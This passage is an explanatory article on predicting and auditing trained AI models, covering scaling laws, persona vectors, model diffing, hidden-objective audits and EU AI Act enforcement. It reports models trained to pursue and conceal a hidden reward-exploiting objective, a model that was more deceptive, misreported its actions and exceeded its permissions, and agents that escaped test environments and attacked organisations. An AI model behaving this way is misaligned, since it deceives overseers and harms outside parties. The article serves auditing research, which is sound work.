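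Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion weights, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of these results from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Here is their version applied to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens:

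```
E                                  1.8172
482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478         0.0815
2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658      0.0752
predicted loss                     1.9739
```

A loss of 1.97 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one in seven. The formula also helps developers divide a compute budget between model size (N) and training data (D). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a fixed amount of compute the loss is lowest when α times the second line equals β times the third. For Chinchilla these products are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so on this fit DeepMind's division was close to optimal.

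Researchers had to find these constants by training hundreds of models rather than deducing them from the training code, and a different recipe or dataset would give different values. The form of the equation is also a choice. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that general-purpose curve-fitting methods match the Chinchilla data better than the Chinchilla formula does. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula. When both formulas were fitted to all the runs in one collection, their errors far outside the fitted range were similar (2.32 for the rival and 2.46 for the Chinchilla formula). When they were fitted to a reduced set of runs, the rival's error was 1.57 and the Chinchilla formula's was 9.82.

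Small mistakes in fitting or rounding the constants also affect the predictions. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term about 13% too large for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The team's fitting program had also stopped too early. Even without the rounding, the team's constants predict a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla and give an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 in the corrected fit.

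### From loss to test scores

Users care less about a model's loss than about whether it can answer their questions. Researchers usually forecast a test score y by fitting another curve, such as y = a × e^(cL) + b, which converts the predicted loss L into a score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply.

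Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different projects. Two research groups trained models on the same web text and tested them on Commonsense QA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. One group's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. For another task, measuring loss on computer programs instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better.

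Biderman and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Meta's report on Llama 3 as examples of successful forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. Meta extrapolated the loss on the correct answers to a science test and converted it into a predicted score, which was only slightly too low for the largest Llama 3 model. Each company chose which forecasts to describe, so the reports don't show how often the method fails.

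#### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance, but performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. They called the abilities that appeared this way emergent. If they are right, testing small models may not show what a larger one can do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the marking is all-or-nothing:

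```
each digit right       50%    80%    90%    95%    99%
whole answer right     0.1%   11%    35%    60%    90%
```

The whole-answer score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although the model improves steadily. Someone who had measured accuracy on individual digits could have forecast the rise.

This explains some of the jumps, but Lourie, Hu and Cho note that others remain after researchers change the score. For example, runs on the additions that Zhao and colleagues studied still split into successes and failures when measured by loss.

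An ability is easier to forecast if some measure improves steadily in small models before the ability appears. Finding such a measure after the large model has been trained explains the jump in ability but does not show that anyone could have predicted it. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand, when there may not yet be a test for the ability.

### Forecasting a model's character from its data

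A model's loss does not indicate whether it will flatter its users or give dangerous advice. These traits depend heavily on fine-tuning, and as emergent misalignment shows, even people who read the fine-tuning data may not foresee the result. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed predicting such traits from the model's internal activity.

Their method relies on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that track traits such as sycophancy. Researchers get the model to write some replies that show the trait and others that don't, and record the activity of one layer for each reply. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

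```
v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it
```

The next step is to compare each answer in the training data, y, with the answer that the unmodified model would itself give to the same question, y′. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula, where a is the layer's activity for a question x and an answer:

```
score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]
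```

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, which measures how far the difference points along v. Suppose the training answer scores 5 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 2. The difference is 3, so training on this example will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also scored 5, the difference would be 0, and we would expect the example not to change the model's sycophancy.

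According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the 2025 paper reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much the model then showed the corresponding trait. Researchers can measure this movement only after fine-tuning, so the forecast comes from scoring the training data beforehand, which the paper proposed as a way to flag suspicious datasets. The paper also found that training on mathematics problems with wrong solutions made models more "evil", an effect that is hard to guess from reading the problems.

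#### Later tests

Kowal and colleagues tested whether such scores could be used to identify the training examples that produce an unwanted trait. They mixed each of four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, with an equal number of harmless examples. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the model again. The trait became substantially weaker in every setting, and training on only the highest-scoring examples made it stronger. Scoring 1,000 examples with the formula took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for a more elaborate method that worked somewhat better.

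A persona vector may still be poor at predicting which bad trait will appear. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits during fine-tuning and found that the changes lay mostly along one shared direction. A high score for sycophancy might therefore indicate a general shift for the worse rather than sycophancy in particular. The method also needs a model that can already express the trait, so it can't forecast what a network with random weights will become. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) could not build a vector at some checkpoints because the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait.

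Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method on data that looks harmless. They used training sets that shift a model's preferences even though people and language models had screened out any visible connection with the subject. They averaged the activity that a dataset produced in the unmodified model, added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions, and recorded its answers. These are the results for Qwen3-14B when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader:

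```
answer            before    forecast    after fine-tuning
panda             13.4%     25.8%       30.0%
the UK             5.4%     13.0%       11.2%
Ronald Reagan      9.4%     22.0%       98.4%
New York City     75.8%     83.0%        3.4%
```

The forecasts are close for pandas and the UK. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but does not indicate the size of the effect, and the forecast for New York City has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, and someone who did not know the outcome might choose a worse one. The advantage of a forecast is that it took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

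#### Asking a language model to read the data

Outsiders often can't see the internal activity of commercial models. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested forecasts made mainly by reading the data. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular fault, such as deception. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets to obtain the answers, and reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test.

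The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case in which the fault increased than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that simply read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Chen and colleagues did better, scoring 0.801, by dividing up the task. A language model searched the whole dataset and rated how consistently the data pushed towards the fault in question and how strongly it pushed towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had increased in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. This system also beat a forecaster that was given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data.

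Despite its AUROC of 0.801, the system was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. The benchmark also uses multiple-choice questions to measure faults. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, models usually did better on those questions, but in long simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the study did not cover reinforcement learning.

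#### From one topic to another

Forecasts become more accurate if developers can fine-tune the model and test it on one topic. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the trait appeared in others. They converted each rate p into z, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The results then fell roughly on a straight line:

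```
z(other topic) = α + β × z(trained topic)
```

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 (invented values). A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to 61%.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the step size or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, so less of it spread to other topics. One exception was OLMo-3, which had a slope of 0.16 in one pair of topics, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

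### Which texts will a model memorise?

Developers may also want to predict which training texts a model will be able to repeat word for word, since some could be private. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Stella Biderman tried to do this for individual passages. Checkpoints saved partway through the large model's training gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models. This makes sense because a checkpoint had the same starting weights as the finished model and was trained on the same texts in the same order. But a developer has to pay for part of the training run to get a checkpoint.

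The team judged its own forecasts insufficient, and Biderman and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved in 2026. Models rarely memorise a passage they have seen only once unless it follows a common template. They absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, and they gradually forget early passages that don't come up again.

Researchers succeeded with a more general prediction, that models would be more likely to memorise texts that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one.

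### Predict, intervene, design

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should make such predictions routinely. They criticise the habit of patching problems only after they appear in a finished model. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but left the model as biased as before.

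One proposal lists three abilities, each harder than the last, as signs of progress. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

By this standard, they consider prediction routine only for loss. They praise memorisation research for stating predictions in advance and testing them. Circuits research includes promising work on how circuits form, but most of it still describes finished models. They are most critical of fairness research, which they say measures bias but cannot predict it. For instance, nobody can say what share of the people in a set of training pictures must be women for an image generator to draw women at a chosen rate, and setting the share equal to that rate doesn't work.

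*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) is an early example of using predictions about what a model will learn to design its training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used sparse autoencoders to find concepts that were more common in the preferred replies. They could then list unwanted traits that a model might learn and discourage one by, for example, subtracting a score for it from the reward. To test this, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. Models learned the traits, and the corrections substantially reduced them, though more for some traits than others.

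Biderman and colleagues warn that someone can fit a curve to past runs without understanding what causes the result. The scaling law for loss is largely such a curve, and it may be all a developer needs to plan a similar run. An explanation matters more when the next run differs from the earlier ones, because a fitted curve does not show which differences will make its predictions fail.

### Training a small copy instead of reading the code

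The most direct way to find out what a recipe does is a pilot run, in which developers train a much smaller model with the same code. The placement of normalisation is a good test of this approach. Normalisation rescales the numbers in a network so that they stay within a moderate range, and a transformer can apply it before or after each layer's calculation, f:

```
before:   x = x + f(norm(x))
after:    x = norm(x + f(x))
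```

The two lines contain the same parts in a different order, and a reader can't easily tell which will train better. Researchers needed nearly three years, and a mathematical analysis of the gradients, to settle on normalising first. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reached the same answer by training models with 4 million to 134 million weights. Their more than 1,500 pilot runs together used only as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion weights. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model one-eighth the size takes one sixty-fourth as much compute to train. The team already knew which answer to expect, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a new prediction would be.

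Small models are more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the step size, so they need careful tuning. In a random search, 7.9% of settings brought a model with 4 million weights close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 settings for each model size, they found no usable scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. A poorly tuned trial run on a small model can therefore make a harmless edit look damaging.

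Predictions from pilot runs also become less reliable the further developers extrapolate. Fits based on separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the sizes tested but diverged widely for much larger models, mainly because E, the loss that remains at unlimited size, is hard to estimate from small models. In the normalisation experiment, normalising first was better at every size where the fit was reliable. But when each version was given its own value of E, the fitted curves predicted that normalising afterwards would be better at large enough sizes.

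Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their size or architecture differs, so developers can compare two versions of the code by loss alone. This doesn't hold when the data differ. A pilot that compares two datasets therefore has to test the abilities themselves, and a small model may not have them yet. A small model may also not show the bad behaviour that a larger one would. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment mainly in more capable models, so a small copy trained on the same insecure code might have seemed safe.

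Pilots are best at revealing mistakes that affect every update. A brief run with a small model would very probably have exposed the reversed sign at OpenAI, because the faulty model soon wrote nothing but explicit text. Reading the code works better for instructions that a pilot never carries out:

```
if number_of_weights > 10_000_000_000: reward = -reward
```

A developer could train a thousand small models with this line in the code and see nothing wrong, but anyone who read the line would know how it affects a large model's reward.

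## What can an inspector learn from code, data, weights and tests?

An inspector who reads a training script may notice a line that no pilot run would execute, such as one that reverses the reward only for very large models. But the inspector can learn little from the script about what a model picked up from its data. Regulators and outside auditors rarely get the code, data and weights together, and often can only send prompts to the finished model.

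### Reading the code

Source code is most informative about decisions programmers wrote down. It can reveal the reward in a training script, a filter that blocks certain words, or a plain fault like Apple's repeated line.

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. The program estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a fixed number, and adds up the results. These were some of the numbers at the time:

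```
like                                          0.5
repost                                        1
reply                                        13.5
reply that the post's author responds to     75
report                                     −369
```

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The post scores 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.369 = −0.049, so the small chance of a report outweighs the chances of a like and a reply combined. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from their own feeds.

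However, a neural network with about 48 million weights estimated the probabilities, and Twitter published neither the weights nor the training data. Readers of the code could see how much a high probability of being reported would lower a post's score, but not which posts the network would give a high probability. If it had learned to give higher probabilities to posts in a certain dialect, the published code would have been the same.

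In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, in which a transformer based on its Grok model makes the predictions. Its programmers say they removed every hand-made feature, meaning every signal a person had chosen for the program to use. That moves more of the system's behaviour into the weights, so an inspector can learn less from the code.

#### Is disclosure the right demand?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an organisation to account for automated decisions. It is not sufficient because readers often can't work out what the code will do, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can do so for every program. Readers also can't tell whether the organisation used the code it published. For example, an official could run a flawless lottery program repeatedly until a friend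 wins, and the code would not show this.

An organisation can prove some facts about a program without disclosing it. Before making any decisions, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works much like a SHA-256 hash of the program's text, so it can't secretly switch programs later. It can then show that a particular decision came from the committed program by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. For a lottery, the commitment must also fix the source of the random numbers.

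These methods show that an organisation followed its own procedure, which may still be a bad one. If the procedure includes a neural network, the commitment has to cover the weights as well as the code, because the code alone doesn't determine the decisions.

### Searching for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how much more an inspector can find with access to data and weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, and challenged other researchers to discover it. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the scores are wrong.

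Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim instead of 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim when users asked about it.

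Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told anything about its training. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts as an ordinary customer can, did not.

The successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its aim in the assistant's replies, but it could still reveal the flaws when made to write the user's side of a conversation.

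The result supports giving auditors wider access, but it comes from only four teams. Since the three successful teams had both weights and data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The data were also unusually revealing, because some of the documents described the flaws outright. If a company accidentally gave a model a bad objective, the training data would probably not describe it.

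The search is also hard to automate. In a follow-up at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the task to an AI agent, which found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Programmers use a tool called diff to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program. A list of changed weights would be far less useful, because fine-tuning can slightly alter millions of them and no single change has an obvious meaning. Researchers have therefore developed model diffing methods, which compare what two versions of a model compute or write.

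Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version of this. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

```
δ = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before
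```

in the middle layer of the network. They then made δ readable in two ways. One was to convert it into the words it most resembles. The other was to add a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model wrote, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. When they did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

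To measure how much this helps an inspector, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned 20 of the 33 test models themselves, using false facts. The other 13 came from earlier research and included models with emergent misalignment and one that had developed a preference for cats through training on number sequences. In each interaction, the agent could send one prompt to both versions of a model.

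```

broad aim    most of the

found        details found
activity differences, 5 interactions      91%            30%
prompts only, 50 interactions             39%             1%
```

The standard for the first column was low. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the general topic, such as baking cakes, and for a misaligned model, it had to notice either the topic or the bad advice. Even so, access to the model's internal activity clearly helped, because the agent did much better and needed a tenth as many prompts.

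#### Why the traces are there

The traces are strong because each of these models learned from a very uniform dataset. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activity along δ with its value before fine-tuning. All three models they examined became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

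Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, substantially so even at one ordinary passage for every ten examples. With equal amounts of ordinary text and examples, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Mixing also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but the effect on the other two was much smaller. A developer could therefore remove most of the traces and keep most of the change in behaviour, perhaps without intending to hide anything.

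The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to laboratory models that happen to be easy to read, and an inspector should expect a lower figure for a commercial model.

#### Other ways to compare

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once. Autoencoders trained with different seeds find partly different features, so comparing separate lists for the two versions could mislead. A crosscoder produces a single list and shows which features changed. The paper's improved crosscoder found features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only about as well as methods that don't use them.

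An inspector can also compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text and when the model's replies look normal. Its method detected hidden objectives better than an earlier one did.

A comparison of two models can find a real difference but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods correctly identified that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but missed the assumption about gender. In another test, the methods found previously undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini, so the approach can still give customers useful information about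 an update.

Model diffing also needs a suitable earlier version, and it won't reveal a fault that both versions share. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of models can hide a behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Tests show directly what a model did under the tested conditions. Predicting its behaviour elsewhere from them requires assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much can be inferred under generous assumptions. They assume an observer has unlimited records of what an AI did and what resulted. They also assume that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed conditions and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

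Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. There are five equally common types of patient. Two types have good blood pressure, and A cures one while B cures both. The other three have poor blood pressure, and each treatment cures one of them. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

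The AI's choice will depend on what it expects to happen to the three types that previously had poor blood pressure. The records don't show how these patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Two sets of expectations both fit the records perfectly:

```
types of patient cured, out of five      A      B
without the drug (observed)              2      3
with the drug, first expectations        1      4
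with the drug, second expectations       4      2
```

An AI with the first expectations will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. Their past behaviour could have been identical, so the observer could not tell from any amount of it which AI the hospital has.

The records still narrow the possibilities. With the drug, B must cure at least the two types that it cured when their blood pressure was good, and A can cure at most four, since it failed with one such type. Someone could rule out A only if B's worst possible result were better than A's best:

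```
share cured by B          share cured by A          share with
with good pressure   >    with good pressure   +    poor pressure
```

In the example this would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. But suppose 90% of the patients in the records had good blood pressure, and that B's cures in this group amounted to 80% of all patients and A's to 30% (these figures are invented). The condition becomes 0.8 > 0.3 + 0.1, which is true, so the AI will not choose A. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common in the past.

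This calculation works because the observer knows exactly what the drug does. Bellot and colleagues also considered an AI that learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. They proved that the observer then can't rule out any action, however much past behaviour is on record. Information about the new patients helps, and so do records from several settings.

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the original example, B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI's expectations may be slightly wrong even in familiar conditions, the lower limit falls to −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the AI pursues a substitute for health that agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy. If the inspector knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to health, the limit is −1, and the records contain no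 information about the AI's choice.

These worst-case results identify which actions an observer can't rule out, but not how likely those actions are. An inspector who knows how developers trained a system, or can examine its internal activity, may be able to rule out more. But the problem does occur in practice. The 100 BERT models scored alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on unusual ones.

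### Tests that stopped a release

Tests are much better at showing that a fault exists than that none does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after the company's own tests found several problems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

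These faults may be connected with an improvement in the model's persistence. OpenAI designed the model for long tasks with little human help, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A test that counted only completed tasks might have favoured the new model.

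This time OpenAI had tests for the relevant behaviour and acted on them, unlike with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Outsiders still can't judge how serious the problem was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations.

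A model that is worse than its predecessor is being compared with one that may itself be unsafe. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market. In simulations, it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside programs and components that other software relies on).

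### What European authorities can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities a legal right to some of this access. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 lets national authorities demand the documentation and the datasets used for training and testing. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, an authority can request the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and has already found that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents are insufficient. Putting the code last makes sense for a trained model, because an inspector may learn less from its code than from its data or test results.

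Authorities will have little occasion to use this power for some time. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Article 92 allows the European Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though the other technical means could presumably include them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office normally begins by demanding documents and information under Article 91, and can move on to its own evaluation if the answers are not enough.

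The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it says its first choice is informal technical discussions with companies.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about another model, Mythos, without getting access.

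#### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. In one set, according to Mondaq, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

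Much of the Commission's attention has been on incidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what document requests can reveal.

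In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore used Article 91 in these cases and had not announced an inspection of either company's models under Article 92.

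The extent of the powers is also uncertain. The Act exempts some research, and the incidents happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Staffing may be another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

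| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running code | The stated reward, hand-written filters and rules, plain faults, instructions that tests never trigger | What the model learned from its data, or whether the published code is the code in use |
| Training data | Topics, planted documents, consistent patterns in the examples | How the model will generalise from them |
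| Weights and internal activity | Features and circuits linked to a behaviour, traces of some hidden objectives | A complete list of what the model may do |
| Two versions of a model | What an update changed, especially after narrow fine-tuning | Faults present in both versions, and many effects of broad or mixed training |
| Prompts and tests | Faults that occur under the tested conditions, and roughly how often | The absence of faults under new conditions |
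| The developer's documents and answers | Known incidents, safety procedures, results of internal tests | Problems that the developer has missed or left out |
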